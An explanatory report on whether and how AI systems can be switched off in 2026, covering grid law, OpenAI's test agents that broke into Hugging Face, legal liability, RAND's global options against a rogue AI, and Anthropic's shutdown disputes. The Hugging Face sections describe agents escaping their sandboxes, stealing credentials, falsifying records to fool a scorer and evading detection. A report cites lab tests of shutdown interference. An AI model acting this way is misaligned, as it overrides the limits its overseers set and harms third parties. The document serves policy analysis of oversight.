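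During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch from the grid to their backup generators, which left more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The department assumed that the computers would stay on.

Section 215A of the same act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the Secretary of Energy order owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment to take emergency measures for up to fifteen days at a time. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. Such emergencies include attacks through electronic communication that endanger the grid. The agent in the colocation scenario has broken into utilities, so its attack might qualify. But the statute uses the phrase "malicious act", and it is unclear whether software that nobody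 directed can commit one. The measures must also be meant to protect or restore the grid, so the section would probably not apply if the agent were attacking only hospitals.

A president could try to act without a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress. A utility that received a presidential order to cut off a data centre could argue that the order was invalid for the same reason. It might also comply, particularly if the danger looked real.

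State law governs most retail electricity service. A utility generally has to serve its customers on published terms, which allow disconnection for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, but not usually for dangerous software. A state utility commission could add that reason, but normally only after a formal proceeding. Governors' emergency powers differ from state to state, and some may allow disconnections that the published terms do not. Utilities would also worry about being sued for disconnecting a customer by mistake or for refusing to disconnect one they should have.

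Colgan and colleagues consider going to court the realistic option when private companies will not act voluntarily. An American federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, and without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent enough. In 2011 the Justice Department obtained one against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and used a substitute server to send the infected machines a command that stopped the malicious program. But investigators already knew which servers controlled the network.

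In the colocation scenario, the hacking and extortion would give the government grounds to sue the firm, and a judge might well order the building's operator to turn off the firm's machines. An order against the electricity company would be harder to get, since the company has done nothing wrong by selling power. The All Writs Act lets federal judges require outsiders to help carry out a court's orders. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled. Disconnecting a whole building is a much heavier demand, and a judge might refuse if the operator could turn off a single tenant instead.

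The main weakness of this route is still delay. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that the process could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

### Electricity as a means of control

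Electricity may be more useful for controlling AI before an emergency than during one. A large data centre needs land, transformers, permits and usually a grid connection, and its owner cannot easily hide it. Harvard researchers studied the emissions of the 400 largest in the United States, according to PBS News' *Study reveals energy demands and emissions of America's data centers* (2026). A company that wants a grid connection has to deal with a utility and often a regulator, and either could set safety conditions before the company gets it.

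Grid operators will soon know more about these sites. Data centres were not subject to NERC's reliability standards when PJM reviewed the July 2026 event, but federal regulators had ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for them by the end of the year. Wharton describes draft rules that would register the owner and the operator of every computing site of at least 50 MW that connects at 100 kV or more. The rules are meant to keep the grid stable, but someone trying to stop an AI system could also use the register to find out whom to call.

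Electrical switches are also useful because they tend to fail for different reasons from software controls. An agent that has falsified its logs and stolen its owner's passwords still can't close a breaker that an engineer has opened and locked by hand. This protection is weaker where people operate the breaker remotely. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the computers that carry out the shutdown order.

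A regulator could therefore require any data centre seeking a new connection to have a manual breaker on the server side of the backup power, a person on call who can open it, and a regular drill. SB 6 already makes equipment and an agreed procedure a condition of connecting, so the additional engineering would be modest. A law would still have to state who may order the breaker opened and on what evidence.

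The first problem with relying on electricity is that a small site can run a large model. A 50 MW threshold catches the sites that train the largest models, but running a model takes much less power. One rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts and can run at least one copy of most large models. A site with nearly 400 such racks would fall under the threshold, as would many ordinary office buildings with a rack or two in the basement. The smaller the site, the less anyone can learn about it from its electricity use.

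The people in charge may also be unwilling to cut the power. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue. As evidence, it describes companies that saw models planning to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each incident. A legal power to compel a shutdown would deal with reluctant companies if the government were willing to use it.

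That is not certain either. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on the side of Elon Musk's company xAI in a lawsuit over gas turbines at one of its data centres. The Defense Department told the court that the site was critical to national security, according to DiGangi (2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). Any federal order to shut down that data centre would come from a government that was relying on it for military work.

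## OpenAI's models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on computers OpenAI controlled, so it could have ended the attack by stopping the test, without cutting the power. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, eight days after the break-in started. Its staff did not know until then that the agents were attacking anyone.

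### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model caused most of the trouble. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that also took part. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure everything the models could do. It relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, to contain the models.

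Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes, which let them exchange messages and reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. There was far too much material for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. They warn that this model, one of the two under investigation, made mistakes.

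They found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the automatic scorer to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they had no permission for the attack, and a few refused to take part.

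The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected passwords and digital keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They went from a single server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a staging post. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

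### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When it announced the intrusion publicly on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Like Scott Shambaugh, it could defend itself but had no way to switch off the AI system attacking it.

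Most of the attack had already died down. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the test runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of the agents that had been coordinating the others. Nobody had ended these runs in response to the attack.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The people who handled the later alerts did not grasp its significance |
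| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4 to 5 July | The software service crashed, and responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

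Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the decision of 27 June. The delay on 19 July also mattered, because during those hours the agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

On 20 July, OpenAI still had not connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

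Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI needed ten days to account for every running version, even though it had full authority over its own machines. Its staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work using the research model's family. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model itself, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

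### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting, for signs of misconduct, but it was not using this software on the ExploitGym tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about attacking another company. But OpenAI made the estimate after improving its monitors using lessons from the incident, and the monitors may do worse on new kinds of misconduct.

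An alert on 27 June had not led anyone to stop the test, so OpenAI also changed how its staff should respond to alerts. The most severe alerts now page responders at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

Under this rule, staff pause the test when they are uncertain. The staff on call in June had a real alert and knew roughly where it came from, so the rule would have required them to stop the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI might not have classed it that way, since an agent probing an internal network during a hacking test can look like part of the test.

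Software can do a lot in half an hour. Hugging Face recorded about 17,000 actions in under two days, or roughly 180 every half hour. OpenAI is developing a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

### Could someone just have unplugged them?

Cutting power to the right OpenAI machines would have stopped the agents, as far as the company's reports show. Whether this will always work depends on features of AI systems that people have discussed for years.

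*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, came out of a conversation with officials at Britain's Foreign Office. It describes six properties that make a system harder to stop:

- It acts or gains power too quickly for people to respond.
- People do not notice how powerful it is, or that its aims are harmful.
- It is robust, with no single part whose loss would stop it.
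- People depend on it, so that turning it off does damage and some of them resist.
- It can defend itself, for example by hacking, propaganda or legal protection.
- It expands by copying itself or acquiring resources, which often produces the other properties.

A system does not need all six, and enough of any one can make it very difficult to switch off.

In July, the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and OpenAI's staff did not understand what the agents could do even after seeing the message board. But unauthorised internet access had first been seen about six weeks before the break-in. The speed of the spread mattered mostly because OpenAI had already missed this earlier, slower stage.

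The agents could recover from some disruptions. OpenAI wiped the message board when it rebuilt its software service in early July, but the agents made another within days. Ending a run stopped that agent but did not remove what it had left for others. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

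OpenAI's reports describe no theft of model weights, so the models did not expand in the way that would matter most for an off switch. The programs that the agents planted on Hugging Face's servers only carried out instructions, and would have had nothing further to do without a model at OpenAI to send more. It is hard to judge whether the agents could have stolen weights, because they had little reason to try. A copy running somewhere else would not have helped them pass the test.

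No customer relied on the research model, and stopping the test affected none of OpenAI's products. Switching off a model that many businesses use every day would be a harder decision. The response still disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold.

Evidence on whether models defend themselves against shutdown is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs in at least 96 transcripts that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the falsifications the researchers found were small trials. OpenAI's technical report describes no attempt to prevent staff from ending the runs. In some laboratory tests, however, models have interfered with their own shutdown.

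If Anyone Builds It makes the stronger argument that an AI system smarter than people would have reason to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might have found shelter in a hostile country's data centre or be running smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. The July agents, by contrast, wrote out their plans in plain words and were so active that they crashed one of OpenAI's services. Their behaviour does not refute an argument about more capable systems, and the case supports one part of it, that a company can lose control of its agents for days and find out partly from the victim.

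A common reply is that the largest models need rare, expensive AI chips with fast connections between them, so a stolen copy could not be hidden on ordinary laptops. Investigators could search the data centres that have such chips and ask cloud companies about unusual customers. The servers that the agents captured were used to process datasets, which does not normally need AI chips, so they would probably have been useless for running the research model.

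The reply holds for the largest models at present, but it weakens as smaller models improve. As the previous section explained, a single rack of recent chips can run most large models, and many companies own one. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, running on the company's own machines. They had first tried commercial AI services, but those refused material that looked like hacking. A search for hidden copies would also take time, as OpenAI's search of its own machines did.

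### RAND's study of worldwide measures

If a dangerous AI did spread around the world, the available measures would be much cruder. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the government, because no lesser threat could justify the damage the measures would cause.

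One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Many chips might survive even then, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold. The attack could cripple the electricity and communications that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

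Another option is to shut down the internet. The US government could make the largest network companies stop announcing routes to one another, but many of them are outside the country. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses seems easier, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the ten or twenty busiest exchange points and the main undersea cables might disrupt most traffic, but never all of it. Each method would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from every infected computer without using the internet to coordinate.

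The last option is to release other AI programs, either to occupy the computers that the rogue system needs or to find it and delete it. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs too.

The study concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. It excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but says these would probably be better where authorities can identify particular targets.

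### Whether OpenAI was negligent

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. Legal experts said in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* that a lawsuit over such a break-in would most likely be for negligence, so it would matter whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm.

A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, argues that OpenAI had notice from the ExploitGym paper, which appeared on 11 May with OpenAI researchers among its sixteen authors. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because it had used a different flaw from the one assigned. This is stronger evidence that agents ignore the rules of a test than that they would attack another company.

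OpenAI's records look more damaging. On 26 May, agents in a separate training exercise used leaked credentials to create files on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this incident with the July attack, and its staff may not have known about the incident when it happened. But around the same time, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission, and a court could ask what a careful company would have found if it had looked further.

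Like the bookkeeper who carried on with her call, OpenAI had a warning (the alert of 27 June) and a working off switch two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI could answer that stopping the test in June would have changed nothing, because it would have repaired the service and started again, as it did in July. Hugging Face might have a stronger claim over the restart, because starting a test is an act and the claim would not depend on the rules about omissions. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, two days after finding signs of a takeover, and agents were back on the internet by the next day.

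Almost everything outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period under review formally began on 26 June, but almost all of their data dates from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. In a lawsuit, Hugging Face could demand OpenAI's internal messages and question the staff who were on call.

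Even if Hugging Face proved that OpenAI was careless, it might not recover all its costs, most of which were probably for staff time, outside investigators and new credentials. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, though Hugging Face could argue that servers it had to rebuild count as damaged property. OpenAI could also ask for the damages to be reduced because Hugging Face's software had flaws, or because some Hugging Face users had left their credentials in public. Where California's AB 316 applied, OpenAI could not argue as a defense that the agents had acted autonomously.

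A claimant might try strict liability instead. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where serious harm can happen despite reasonable care. Testing hundreds of hacking agents with reduced safeguards somewhat resembles such activities, but a court would be extending the rule to a new field.

### Why computer crime laws fit badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says that the agents' reported actions would probably violate it if a person had done them. But the Act requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* points out that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. A company's intent normally has to come from someone who works for it, so the agents can't supply it.

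Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest using the part of the Act that punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to test hacking agents with fewer safeguards and an indirect link to the internet. But the prosecutor would also have to prove that the access was intentional, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents away from outside computers.

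They cite the case of Robert Morris, a student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but the program had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. In 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction. He had not meant to cause damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers.

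Victims can also sue under the Act, but they face the same problem because they must first prove a violation. The Act also rules out claims based on negligent software design. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but an order cannot remove the intent requirement. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document why they reduced safeguards and who approved it. Such records could help defeat an accusation of recklessness, but they could also prove that the company knew about the risk.

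Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, legislators introduced a bill on AI off switches.

If a laboratory's agents get out during a similar test in future, it will find it hard to argue that this was unforeseeable. At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that it had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Two of the three had not noticed.

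Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted on the day of OpenAI's announcement that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". The remark would help OpenAI more against a criminal charge than against a negligence claim, which does not require malice. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), Delangue called for $100 million of compute to build cyber defences and for the details of the hack to be released. OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August.

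## Who could switch off Anthropic's models in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models, and within hours Anthropic had shut off access to both for all customers. Three months earlier the Pentagon had barred the company from supplying the military, partly because officials feared it might disable its model Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not do this. It controlled its ordinary customers' access to Claude, but the Pentagon and its contractors ran their own copies.

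### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable is the public version, with filters that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos has fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for cyber defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users'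 nationality in real time. With a verified list of American users, it might have kept the models available to many of them.

Anthropic stopped accepting requests for two models and kept serving the others, without anyone cutting the electricity. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud business, which also offers Claude, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". This was one of the least disruptive levels at which to stop an AI system, and it was easy to reverse because the weights still existed. But it worked only because the developer obeyed and nobody else had a copy to run.

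The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable's filters and used the model to find flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem. If its tests are right, though, the shutdown did little to keep this ability from attackers.

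On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, nineteen days after the order. Customers who used Fable through outside cloud companies waited longer. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

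Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the department, especially about foreigners' access. Users worldwide regained access to Fable at the same time, which suggests that officials were mainly worried about the filters, and that nationality mattered because export law gave them a way to act.

### A power without rules for its use

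The government did not publish the legal basis for the order. Alan Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of sensitive goods and know-how. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence from then on, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

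Whether the regulations apply this broadly depends on what the department treated as the export. Model weights are the clearest candidate, but they stay on the servers when a customer asks a question. A control on weights would therefore affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. It might also deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

The department could instead treat dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. To justify a ban on all foreign use, it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers.

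On the broadest reading, any use of the model from abroad is an export. American export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on someone else's servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law plainly covered such use.

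Rozenshtein mainly objected that the power had no defined process and no standards for when the government could use it. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, so a company could not tell from the June order what would cause the next one. He argued that Congress would have to write a proper framework if the government meant to switch models on and off. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent procedure set by statute. Officials could restrict a model without an order, too. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to.

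### The Pentagon's fear of a remote shutdown

The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, had been using versions of Claude made for national security work. In early 2026 it wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he might declare it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk.

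Court records show that officials feared a shutdown. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's case. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or change how it behaved, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

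One reason was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked the questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

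In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified networks, Newsday reported. In sworn statements in the California case, Anthropic said that it gives the Pentagon or a contractor a finished model, that this copy does not change afterwards, and that updating it means training a whole new model to replace it.

| | Fable 5, sold to the public | Claude on military networks |
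|---|---|---|
| Who could stop it | Anthropic, as it did on 12 June | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Whether Anthropic could see requests | Yes, it kept customer data for 30 days | No |
| Whether Anthropic could block a request | Yes, through its filters | No |
| How Anthropic could enforce its usage rules | By refusing requests or closing access | Only through the contract |
| Who decided when to install a new version | Anthropic | The Pentagon, after testing |

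Michael had also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He was referring to a meeting where the company had offered to consider exceptions to its two bans if the Pentagon called to ask. Such a call might have mattered under the contract, but Anthropic had no technical way to stop officers who didn't call.

### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case. The government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence and had stopped arguing that the company could interfere with a running model. Government lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public.

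Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under that Act upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. When Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use AI "trapped in amber". The judges also held that the company's good intentions made no difference under this law.

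The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law she had applied, which refers to sabotage by an adversary. But the two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its public statements.

The rulings also concern different kinds of control. Lin's point about the installed copy is hard to dispute, since a vendor with no connection to a model cannot turn it off. The majority was more concerned with the Pentagon's need for new versions. Anthropic could withhold a new version, leaving the military with an ageing model, or train one to behave in ways the Pentagon didn't want. Testing might miss a hidden behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. But either would be a slow and uncertain way to interfere with an operation, and Lin found no articulable basis for thinking that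 Anthropic planned anything of the kind.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into security risks. The majority took "deny", one of the harms listed in the Act, to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a supplier that openly enforces limits on how its product is used may be a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the Act was aimed at deception and subversion. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

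### What a vendor without a switch can be blamed for

The appeals court decided only whether the Pentagon could stop buying from a supplier it distrusted. A claim for damages would depend on what the supplier did and whether that caused harm.

Suppose Claude keeps maintenance records on a military network and wrongly marks worn helicopter parts as replaced. Staff notice several errors but leave it running, and three weeks later a helicopter crashes. Anthropic can't be at fault for failing to switch the model off, because it could neither do so nor see the records. The staff, who noticed the errors and could have stopped it, are much easier to fault, although American law makes it hard to sue the government over military activities.

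Anthropic might still be responsible for what it did before handing over the model, for example if it knew from its own tests that Claude invented maintenance entries, or if it exaggerated Claude's reliability. If other customers reported the same fault later, a court could ask why Anthropic hadn't warned the Pentagon. The lack of an off switch would not excuse that failure, because Anthropic could have given the warning by telephone.

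Warnings are particularly important for military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court protected contractors from some claims over defective designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how this rule would apply to a general-purpose AI model, whose behaviour nobody can specify precisely.

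Amodei had told the Pentagon in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If the department had used it for that anyway and people had been killed by mistake, the emails would have helped Anthropic defend itself and made the department's decision harder to justify. A vendor that controls each new version would also find it harder to excuse leaving a known fault in the next one.

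### Who bore the cost of switching off

Fable's users lost the service on 12 June. 9to5Mac reported that in Anthropic's own products, conversations already under way on Fable ended with an error, while new ones ran on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older model. Software that called Fable directly also got an error until someone switched it to another model.

About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos models through Project Glasswing. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but because of it, any of these firms that had moved to Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Foreign partners were still waiting for access at the end of June.

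The damage was probably modest because Fable had been public for only three days and few businesses could have depended on it yet. The same order a year later might have stopped work at thousands of companies.

Customers had little prospect of compensation from Anthropic if it shut off their service. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article for a British industry group, quotes standard terms under which Anthropic can suspend a service the law prohibits and accepts "no liability" for the customer's losses. In the article's example, an accountancy practice uses an AI agent to sign up new clients. If a shutdown cost £6,000 in temporary staff and £4,000 in lost fees, the practice would bear the whole £10,000 unless its insurance covered the interruption. It might also owe money to clients if it had promised them a deadline without a similar exclusion of liability.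 Keeping the model in a British data centre would not have prevented a shutdown, because the American developer could still have closed access.

These terms make it cheaper for a developer to obey a shutdown order, or to act early when it suspects danger. But the customer bears the cost of a risk it can't control, and can only prepare, for example by keeping a second supplier or a way to do the work by hand. Since June, regulators and courts have had more reason to expect such preparation. A hospital that loses its AI system can't easily call the loss unforeseeable, and a patient harmed as a result never agreed to the developer's terms.

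The Pentagon dispute was costly for companies that had built Claude into products for the government. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced contract terminations and might have to rebuild their products. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

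Federal agencies differed in how quickly they could do without Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's announcement. The Pentagon, which had called it an unacceptable threat, allowed 180 days for its removal. The Pentagon could presumably have turned Claude off much sooner, but it would not have had a replacement ready.

### Safe fallback

One proposal for limiting this kind of damage is "safe fallback". An AI company would plan in advance how to move each important use of a powerful model to a weaker but more trustworthy one, or to ordinary software, in an emergency. Regulators would require such plans, much as hospitals have to keep backup generators.

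In the proposal's main example, a company uses GPT-5 to watch for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are working together to launch an attack. It notifies the company and sends the company's requests to GPT-4 instead, with the instructions adjusted for the older model. The company puts human security staff on call to make up for the weaker monitoring. Once engineers have understood and fixed the problem, GPT-5 returns to service. OpenAI and the company would have agreed on and tested each step beforehand.

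Anthropic did part of this in June by starting new conversations on older models. It also does the same with single requests, passing any that Fable's filters block to Opus 4.8. But software that called Fable directly had no automatic replacement. A sudden stop could do the most harm there, because there may be no person to choose another model.

Switching automatically also has risks. A program written for Fable may give worse results on an older model without anyone noticing, and for some jobs an error message is safer than a bad answer. That model may also share the fault that made the shutdown necessary, especially if the same company trained it with similar methods. The proposal doesn't specify which systems would be good enough to fall back on, and the answer probably differs by job.

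A tested fallback would make it easier to decide to switch a model off, because doing so would not stop everything that relied on it. The fallback would also weaken a company's excuse for leaving a dangerous model running. But cutting the power to a data centre would stop the fallback too, unless it ran somewhere else.

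## Proposed laws requiring an off switch in the United States and Britain

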